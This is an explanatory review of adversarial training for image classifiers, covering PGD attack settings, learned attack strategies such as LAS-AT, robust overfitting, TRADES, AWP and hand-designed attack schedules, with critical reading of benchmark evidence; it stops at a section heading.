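# Learnable attack strategies for adversarial training

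## What is adversarial training, and which settings does its attack need?

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm alters a batch of images to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered images instead of the originals. This algorithm, called the attack, has a few numerical settings. Researchers have mostly chosen these by hand and kept them fixed throughout training, but since 2022 some have trained a second network to choose them for each image. Judging whether this helps requires knowing what the settings do and how researchers measure robustness.

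### Adversarial examples and the threat model

A classifier takes an image, gives every class a score, or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the prediction is wrong. The standard example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, starts with a photograph that a network labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the same network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of 0.007 is less than two levels on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use.

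"Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can claim to be robust. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three distance measures in common use. The work on learned attack settings relies on the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|.$$

The attack may change any number of pixels, each by at most the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. From here on, budgets and step sizes are in units of 1/255, so this budget is written ε = 8.

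A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Attackers are usually assumed to have "white-box" access, which means they know the network's architecture and all its weights. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as realistic because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and then use the same attack on the original. But they concede that none of their three distance measures matches human perception perfectly.

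### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_w$ is the target network with weights $w$, $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal D$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

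The inner problem, the maximum, is the attack: it holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer problem, the minimum, is the training: it adjusts the weights to make the average worst-case damage small. If the resulting value is low, no attack within the budget can do much damage on average on the data in question, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, but the loss is not concave in δ, so people settle for an approximation for networks of practical size.

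Training also needs a gradient of the outer problem with respect to $w$, and the function there contains a maximum. The obvious recipe is to find the worst δ, freeze it, and take an ordinary gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$. Mądry and colleagues justify the recipe with Danskin's theorem. For a single image, write $g(w,\delta)=L(f_w(x+\delta),y)$ and $\phi(w)=\max_\delta g(w,\delta)$. Suppose that the set of permitted δ is compact (closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ box is), that $g$ is differentiable in $w$ for every δ, and that $\nabla_w g$ is continuous in both arguments. Then the derivative of φ in a direction $h$ is

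$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(w)} h^{\top}\nabla_w g(w,\delta),$$

where $\Delta^*(w)$ is the set of all maximisers. If there is just one maximiser, $\delta^*$, this reduces to $\nabla\phi(w)=\nabla_w g(w,\delta^*)$, so the frozen-δ recipe gives the exact gradient. Moving $w$ a little does move the worst δ a little, but $\delta^*$ already sat at a maximum, so to first order the shift adds nothing.

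Real networks do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Common building blocks such as the ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs) are not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that the exceptions form a set of measure zero and that training will not land on them. Attacks also find local maxima, not global ones. They address this by shrinking the permitted set to a region where the local maximum is the global one. The theorem then applies, but to a weaker adversary.

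They also claim, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, provided the gradient is not zero. But their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises φ. When maximisers tie, a step against the gradient may not lower φ. For example, if $g(w,\delta)=\delta w$ with δ between −1 and 1, then $\phi(w)=|w|$. At $w=0$ every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, and a step against it to $w=-0.1$ raises φ from 0 to 0.1. The theorem does guarantee descent where the maximiser is unique. Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties may be common. When they restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, and in their wider experiments the local maxima were far apart.

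The theorem is therefore better read as a motivation than as a guarantee. The stronger evidence is that the adversarial loss fell consistently in their training runs. The outer gradient still trains the network only against the adversary that the inner search managed to imitate. After training on examples from a crude one-step attack, their wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.1% of one-step examples but 0.0% of examples from a multi-step attack.

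### Projected gradient descent and its three settings

That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard approximation to the inner maximum. It starts from a random point inside the budget, $x^0=x+u$, with each entry of $u$ uniform between −ε and ε. It then repeats, for $I$ iterations,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f_w(x^{t}),y\big)\Big).$$

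The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether making the pixel brighter or darker raises the loss. The attack uses only the sign, not the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size α. The projection Π then clips each pixel to the range from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$ and to the valid brightness range. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. The one-step attack mentioned above, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Because of the random start, the network trains on a differently altered copy of the same image each time the image is used.

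Three numbers therefore specify the attack. The budget ε defines the problem the attack solves, while the step size α and the number of iterations $I$ determine how well the attack solves it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call a combination of the three an attack strategy, and give ε = 8, α = 2, $I$ = 10 as the typical hand-set one. Their method, *LAS-AT*, uses a second network to choose the strategy.

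With ε = 8, α = 2 and ten iterations, a pixel whose original brightness is 100 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108, where it stays while its gradient remains positive. Other pixels may still be moving during the remaining iterations, and their movement can flip this pixel's gradient and send it back down. With a random start, the pixel may need more steps to reach 108. If it begins at 92, the bottom of its range, it needs eight, so ten iterations are enough. The CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues uses the same ε and α but only seven iterations, which would leave the pixel at 106.

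The general rule is that an iteration moves a pixel by at most α, and clipping can only shorten the move, so

$$|x^{I}_i-x^{0}_i|\le \alpha I,$$

and an attack that starts from the original image ends within $\min(\varepsilon,\alpha I)$ of it. With ε = 8, α = 0.5 and ten iterations from a clean start, no pixel can move further than 5, whatever the stated budget. Raising ε alone would change nothing at all. Having $\alpha I\ge\varepsilon$ lets a pixel reach the limit without ensuring that it does, because its gradient may keep changing sign. Steps can also be too long. At α = 2ε a single step carries a pixel from anywhere in its range to one end of it, so the search jumps between corners of the box and never tries anything in the interior.

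A September 2026 paper on robot control, *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026), shows how much the step size alone can matter. It studied policies that steer a robot arm from camera images. The attack uses signed gradient steps to optimise a patch in the camera's view. Jiang kept the optimisation budget at 11 epochs, with the same random seed and batch size, and raised only the step size, from 0.0001 to 0.005. The undefended policy's success rate fell from 18.5% to 2.5% on a task with a can and from 70.0% to 47.5% on a task called "square", with 200 trials per figure. A step of 0.0005 was enough to bring the can task down to 3.0%. Adversarial fine-tuning of the policy's image encoder recovered 44% of the success lost to the weaker attack, but only 7.3% of that lost to the stronger one. This is one author's result on two tasks, and a patch is a different threat from a small change to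 every pixel. Still, the result is roughly what the travel rule predicts when the steps are short and their number is fixed.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images after a specified attack, so it depends on the attack used. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out. A weak attack gives a loose bound, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

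PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50 mean PGD run for 10, 20 and 50 iterations at test time. Extra iterations strengthen the attack at first, then mostly stop helping. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against 7 iterations and 45.8% against 20. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its iteration count.

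The choice of loss is another weak point. When a network is very confident in the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence where almost every gradient entry had vanished. They divided the logits by a constant, which alters no prediction, and PGD began to find adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids probabilities and compares the logits $z$ directly:

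$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a margin of this kind while searching for the smallest change that succeeds. In tables of ℓ∞ robustness, however, "CW" commonly means PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy.

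Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, to remove hand-tuning from evaluation. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version maximizes the cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and maximizes a margin divided by a difference of logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which tries random changes with up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

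AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the figure was over 10% lower. It has since become the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defences.

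Most of the experiments use three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so at a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Results also vary between training runs, so a reported gain of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

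### Robust overfitting and the baselines

The standard baseline is PGD-AT, adversarial training with one fixed PGD strategy. For a while, newer methods appeared to beat it by a wide margin. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, traced much of that margin to when training stops.

In a rerun of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept improving. This effect is called robust overfitting. On ImageNet at ε = 4, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs. Similar overfitting is rare in ordinary training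 on clean images, where long training tends to maintain or improve test accuracy.

Early stopping recovers the lost robust accuracy by keeping the weights from the epoch where it was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties, two kinds of data augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules, but none of these alone did significantly better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data, combined with early stopping, clearly did. Choosing the epoch by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, but the effect seems small. When 1,000 held-out training images were used to choose the epoch instead, a smaller network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the epoch with the best test score. The choice of epoch can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points, so comparing a new method's best epoch with a baseline's last one gives very little evidence that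 the new method is better.

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split robust error into plain mistakes on clean images and correct predictions that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Its loss treats the two parts separately:

$$L\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x),f_w(x')\big),$$

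where the added term penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and the altered image. Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and lifted PGD-20 accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. Early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7% against a 20-step attack in the hands of Rice and colleagues, slightly better than TRADES.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) alters the weights as well as the images. After the attack has produced its examples, AWP shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the training gradient there, and then undoes the shift. This adds about 8% to training time. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the benefit mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. The original CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this, since AWP added 3.5 points to PGD-AT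 at the best epoch and 9.5 points at the last.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares these baselines on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network ten times wider than the basic design. All results are percentages.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW (PGD-100) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 56.10 | 55.79 | 54.19 | 52.60 |
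| PGD-AT + AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 57.94 | 55.96 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 56.07 | 54.20 | 53.08 |
| TRADES + AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 59.12 | 57.07 | 56.17 |

Raising PGD from 20 to 100 iterations lowers each network's robust accuracy by about a quarter of a point, and switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers it by 3.1 to 4.1 points. The second drop is larger than most of the differences between training methods within a column, so a PGD-20 figure from one paper cannot be compared with an AutoAttack figure from another. The robust figures are also slightly too high, because each comes from the epoch that scored best on the test images against that attack.

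## Does one fixed attack setting limit robustness?

For a given threat model, the minimax objective mostly determines the training attack, but a different one could produce a better network against the same test attack. If the attacker at test time has a budget of 8, the objective uses ε = 8 for every image in every epoch, and the best step size and iteration count are whichever bring PGD closest to the maximum loss. However, this objective is only a proxy for what people want from the network. It measures loss on training images, while robust accuracy concerns new ones, and it gives clean accuracy no separate weight.

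Jia and colleagues argue that a fixed attack strategy is too rigid. They expect strong attacks to become useful only later in training, because weak ones already fool the network early on. They also want the strategy to depend on the image because images differ, though they don't measure how much. Finally, they object that a single attack strength commits the network to a single trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

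### Stronger attacks throughout training

A fixed attack with better settings might do as well as a varying one. In their paper's supplement, Jia and colleagues looked for such settings by training ResNet-18, a small network, with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and changing one setting at a time.

The budget had the largest effect. Training at ε = 15 cut clean accuracy to 76.7%, much lower than with any budget up to 8, and only slightly raised robust accuracy against a test attack at ε = 8. The network trained at ε = 15 did worse than the one trained at ε = 8 against attacks with budgets below 8, and better against attacks with budgets above 8. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, saw the same crossover between networks trained at ε = 2 and ε = 8. They also trained networks at every whole-number budget from 1 to 8, and found that clean accuracy fell with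 each gain in robustness.

Training on one-step attacks, which take less compute than PGD, can also reduce clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) compares methods that train this way. With one of them, N-FGSM, clean accuracy fell from 87.4% at a training budget of 4 to 61.2% at 16.

In the sweep by Jia and colleagues, more iterations also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but both changes were slight beyond ten iterations. Step sizes above 2 made little difference to either accuracy. This is unsurprising given the travel rule, since ten steps of 2 already give the attack enough reach. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) likewise found no significant benefit from more than ten steps. It warns that training with fewer than seven steps often produces a network whose gradients mislead attacks, which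 makes the network look more robust than it is.

Training with a slightly larger perturbation budget than the one used for testing seems to help. Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide network on CIFAR-10 and tested it at ε = 8 with a combination of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was 50.80% after training at ε = 8, 51.65% at 8.8 and 51.81% at 9.6. Ten runs of the baseline varied by 0.23 points, so a one-point gain is probably real, even though the figures for 8.8 and 9.6 each come from the better of two runs. Clean accuracy was one to three points lower, while its run-to-run variation was 1.2 points. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the robust gain shrank to under 0.4 points, and TRADES did not benefit in the same way.

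These results matter for learned strategies because they might outperform other methods simply by training the target network on stronger attacks. The strategy network of Jia and colleagues can choose budgets from 3 to 15 and between 3 and 15 iterations. To check whether stronger attacks explained its results, they trained AWP, which also perturbs the weights, with a budget of 15 and 15 iterations. All results are percentages on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

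| Attack used to train AWP | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8, 10 iterations | 80.72 | 55.33 | 54.28 | 51.67 | 49.44 |
| ε = 15, 10 iterations | 66.73 | 52.24 | 52.06 | 48.10 | 47.03 |
| ε = 8, 15 iterations | 80.13 | 55.82 | 55.13 | 51.53 | 49.62 |

Raising the budget to 15 lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and accuracy against AutoAttack by 2.4 points. Adding five iterations made each attack 50% longer and raised accuracy against AutoAttack by 0.18 points, which is well within chance variation. The learned version, LAS-AWP, beat all three on every measure.

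So making the attack uniformly stronger does not help much, and with AWP a large budget does real harm. This rules out uniformly stronger attacks as the explanation for a gain from learned strategies, but only at the extreme settings tested. The controls omit AWP at ε = 9 or 10, the region where Gowal and colleagues found a gain for PGD-AT, and strategies drawn at random from the same ranges. Without a random control, it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from matching the attack to the image and the stage of training, or just from training on a mixture of weak and strong attacks.

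### Changing the strength as training proceeds

Some evidence suggests that the budget affects what a network learns at different stages. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) distinguishes features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A shared feature helps rule out the classes that lack it, but it also raises the score of a wrong class that has it.

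They illustrate the effect of ε with a small model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its shared features. Its loss is the highest wrong score minus the right score, plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. An attacker who can move every feature by ε can shift the gap between two scores by $2\varepsilon(w_1+w_2)$. Minimising the expected loss then gives

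$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}-2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ appears because the wrong class that is hardest to rule out is the one for which the classifier must rely on the weaker of two shared features. As ε grows, $w_2$ therefore reaches zero while $w_1$ is still positive. Wei and colleagues also prove that the chance of classifying an attacked example correctly rises with $w_2$, up to $w_2=w_1$. The weights that minimise the adversarial loss therefore do not give the best robust accuracy, even when the training and test budgets are the same.

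Real networks behaved somewhat similarly. Wei and colleagues measured how much the classes overlap in the features a network uses on adversarial examples. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the overlap score was 16.7 with a training budget of 8, 15.6 with 12 and 14.4 with 16. At the most robust epoch, the scores were 25.6, 18.9 and 17.5. All three fell to about 9 by the end of training, as the networks overfitted. A large budget thus seems to limit shared features from early on, which would be a reason to start with a weaker attack. But each network trained at one fixed budget, so the experiment does not show that changing the budget during training would work better.

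The relation between budget and robust overfitting is also unclear above ε = 8. Up to that point, larger budgets made the late fall in robust accuracy worse, and the fall was much less pronounced at ε = 2. Wei and colleagues report that the trend reverses above 8, because robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at ε = 8, 4.6 at 12 and 3.2 at 16. But the networks trained with larger budgets also had lower best accuracy, and as a share of that accuracy the falls were similar, at 11%, 12% and 10%.

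Direct tests have found no clear benefit from increasing the attack budget gradually. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) raised the budget linearly from 0 to 8 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. With ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, respectively, compared with 48.51% for a fixed budget. *FrameShield* (2025) also reports no significant improvement from a budget that grows throughout training, though its task is detecting unusual events in video.

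Pang and colleagues also tried stopping PGD early once it had fooled the network, allowing more extra steps as training went on. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to between 85.67% and 86.56%, and PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than a point. But AutoAttack accuracy fell by about two points or more, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed most of the loss of robustness. They did not try a budget that keeps growing throughout training or one that goes above 8, so their results are stronger evidence against a short warm-up than against changing the attack in general.

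### Images differ in how much change they tolerate

The case for treating images differently is stronger. Suppose the largest difference at any pixel between a picture of a bird and a picture of a deer is 12. The image halfway between them is within 6 of both, so training at ε = 8 trains the network to label it both "bird" and "deer". Budgets of 4 around the bird and 7 around the deer would not conflict. Balaji and colleagues argue that such conflicts make ε = 8 too large for some CIFAR-10 images, while images far from any other class could be trained with a much larger ε.

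Balaji and colleagues tested the idea by raising an image's perturbation budget when PGD failed to fool the network and lowering it when PGD succeeded. Images that ended up with small budgets were often ambiguous to people, and some visibly changed class at ε = 16. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy against PGD with 1,000 iterations fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 8.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.8. They conclude that individual budgets give a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than any single budget between 1 and 8.

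Their fixed-budget baseline was weak, though. It was a ResNet-18 with 43.79% accuracy against PGD-10, whereas Pang and colleagues reached 53.58% with the same type of network, the same test budget and almost the same clean accuracy. Individual budgets might add less to a well-trained baseline. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) supports this doubt. It notes that MMA, a related method that sets each budget from the smallest change that causes a misclassification, did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

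Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, changing the budget for only a few images at a time. Using one-step training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they ranked each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence, split it into 32 groups, and changed the budget for one group to 4 or 12 while keeping the rest at 8.

Lowering the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, PGD-10 accuracy by 0.47 and CW accuracy by 0.41. Raising it for confident groups slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Raising it for unconfident images could trigger catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adapts to the one-step attack and loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Each group holds only four images per batch, so even a few images can destabilise training.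 Zhao and colleagues explain that the network already misclassifies most of its least confident images, and that strong attacks on them make it learn artefacts of the attack instead of the image's content.

This is the most direct evidence that images tolerate different budgets, but the two robust gains are small, and neither exceeds the half-point sampling error of a single accuracy figure. The instability may also be specific to one-step training, since catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly with one-step attacks. The experiment supports using lower budgets for difficult images, a much simpler rule than having a second network choose all three settings.

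### Ordinary training settings can matter as much

With early stopping, a fixed strategy remains a strong baseline. Rice and colleagues found that it matched TRADES, but Gowal and colleagues, who stopped both methods early and used a stronger test attack, found TRADES 1.1 points ahead. They gained about as much by training PGD-AT at ε = 9.6. Averaging the network's weights during training, which does not change the attack, added 1.4 points.

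Pang and colleagues compared the code behind 21 adversarial training methods and found that the basic settings varied widely. The most important was weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. They trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with the same attack and the three values that earlier papers had used, with these results in per cent:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
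|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

The choice of weight decay changed accuracy against AutoAttack by almost six points, more than any change of attack strength described above, but it barely changed clean accuracy. Someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam also lowered ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy, from 48.51% to 44.04%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the wide network's accuracy against PGD-10 by 6.4 points, and raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the drop.

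A new attack strategy has to beat a baseline trained with the same settings, preferably good ones. Jia and colleagues largely match the settings, since they train each learned version with the defaults of the method it extends. But those defaults may not be good for TRADES, where they kept the original weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and the other settings, just by changing that value to 0.0005. Some of the gain from adding a learned strategy to TRADES might therefore disappear with a better weight decay.

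## How have attack schedules been designed by hand?

Several groups wrote rules for varying the attack before anyone trained a network to do it. Some rules strengthen the attack as training proceeds, and others adjust it to each image. A learned strategy has to outperform these rules, or at least save the work of tuning them.

### Adding attack steps in stages

Curriculum learning means training on easy material first and harder material later. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to PGD because they thought that using a strong attack from the first epoch makes PGD-AT overfit. Their attack takes $k$ steps of size ε/$k$ from the original image, so increasing $k$ makes the search finer without changing its maximum reach of ε. With ε = 8, for example, the attack takes one step of 8 when $k$ = 1 and four steps of 2 when $k$ = 4.

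Training consists of lessons numbered from 0 to $K$, and lesson $l$ uses $l$ attack steps. Lesson 0 is ordinary training on unaltered images. After every epoch, the algorithm attacks a held-out validation set with each number of steps from 0 to $l$, and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every version correctly. If this score does not improve for 10 epochs, the algorithm restores the best weights and starts the next lesson. Cai and colleagues set $K$ to 7 for CIFAR-10 and to 10 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

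The network's progress thus determines when the attack gets stronger, although a person still chooses $K$ and the 10-epoch wait. Because the restored weights are 10 epochs old, each lesson wastes 10 epochs of training, for a total of 80 over the eight CIFAR-10 lessons.

Cai and colleagues addressed two problems. The first was that a network could lose its robustness to attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a ResNet-50's accuracy against the 6-step attack fell from almost 100% after lesson 7 to less than 10% during lesson 9. They countered this with batch mixing, which gives each attack strength used so far an equal share of every batch. The second problem was that networks trained with up to $K$ steps failed against longer attacks. To counter this, Cai and colleagues rounded every pixel to one of 16 levels before the image entered the network. The levels are about 16 apart on the 0 to 255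 scale, so a change of 8 can move a pixel by one level at most.

They tested each part separately. The figures below are percentages for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under a Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD with up to 100 steps, and black-box attacks, which do not use the network's weights.

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
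|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85 | 65.93 |

The headline gain of 20 points compares the bottom right figure with the top left one. Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than PGD-AT, and adding batch mixing made the network almost useless. The network trained with batch mixing but no rounding still resisted attacks of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, so it had adapted to weak attacks without becoming robust. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which hampers gradient attacks unless the attacker works around it. This may explain part of the gain. The experiment is therefore rather poor evidence for raising the number of steps in stages.

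### Measuring how complete each attack is

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's strength, because after the same number of steps PGD may have almost reached a maximum on one image and still be far from one on another. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring the remaining distance directly, using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Its method is called dynamic adversarial training (DART).

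Let $x$ be the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $g=\nabla_x L(f_w(x^t),y)$ the gradient there. FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient predicts anywhere in the permitted box:

$$c(x^t)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(z-x^t)^{\top}g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-(x^t-x)^{\top}g.$$

The second form follows because the best $z$ puts every pixel at whichever end of its range raises the loss. Each pixel therefore contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it can still move in that direction. Suppose ε = 8 and an image has two pixels. The first is already 8 levels above its original value and has a gradient of 0.01 per level, so it can't move any higher and contributes nothing. The second is 3 levels above its original value and has a gradient of −0.002 per level. It can still move down by 11 levels, which would add about 0.022 to the loss,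 so FOSC is 0.022.

FOSC is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has been moved as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss, or when the gradient is zero. The second case is a weakness because a network can be so confident that its gradient vanishes, which makes FOSC close to zero even though the attack has achieved nothing.

DART compares FOSC with a threshold that falls in a straight line as training proceeds. At epoch $e$ the threshold is

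$$c_e=\max\Big(0,\;c_{\max}-\frac{e}{E'}\,c_{\max}\Big).$$

Wang and colleagues set $c_{\max}$ to 0.5, and for CIFAR-10 they set $E'$ to 100 out of 120 epochs. The threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 by epoch 50, and is zero for the last 20 epochs. PGD stops on an image once its FOSC falls below the threshold, or after 10 steps. In the final epochs, nearly every image gets all 10 steps. Implementations should follow the paper's text, because the inequality in the printed pseudocode is reversed and would stop the least complete attacks first.

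Wang and colleagues based the choice to start with weak attacks on an experiment with an eight-layer network. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, which they read as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. When they used one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards, the final network was more robust. This result supports starting with weak attacks, but the explanation is less certain, because FOSC scales with the gradient and would also be low for a barely trained network with a fairly flat loss.

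They also prove a convergence result. Let $J(w)$ be the adversarial training loss, Δ its initial distance from the minimum, σ² a bound on the variance of the gradient estimate, and $B$ a smoothness constant. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most $c$, then over $T$ updates with a suitable step size

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla J(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{B\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2M^2c}{\mu}.$$

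Here $M$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the image changes, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its maximum within the box. The first term shrinks with longer training, and the second comes from incomplete attacks. If $\hat x$ is the example the attack found and $x^*$ is the true worst case, strong concavity gives $\mu\|\hat x-x^*\|^2\le c$, so the weight gradient computed at $\hat x$ is off by at most $M\sqrt{c/\mu}$.

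Strong concavity is a demanding assumption because it allows only one maximum per image, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many that were far apart. The bound also improves as $c$ gets smaller at every stage of training, so it supports solving the inner problem well throughout, and only the experiments support starting with weak attacks.

On CIFAR-10 with the eight-layer network, DART had higher accuracy than PGD-AT on clean images (72.17% vs. 66.31%), against PGD-20 (42.40% vs. 40.02%), and against CW (37.26% vs. 36.33%). Wang and colleagues also retrained the curriculum method. It matched DART on clean images, but its PGD-20 accuracy was only 0.1 points above PGD-AT's and its CW accuracy was lower.

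### Stopping when the network is fooled

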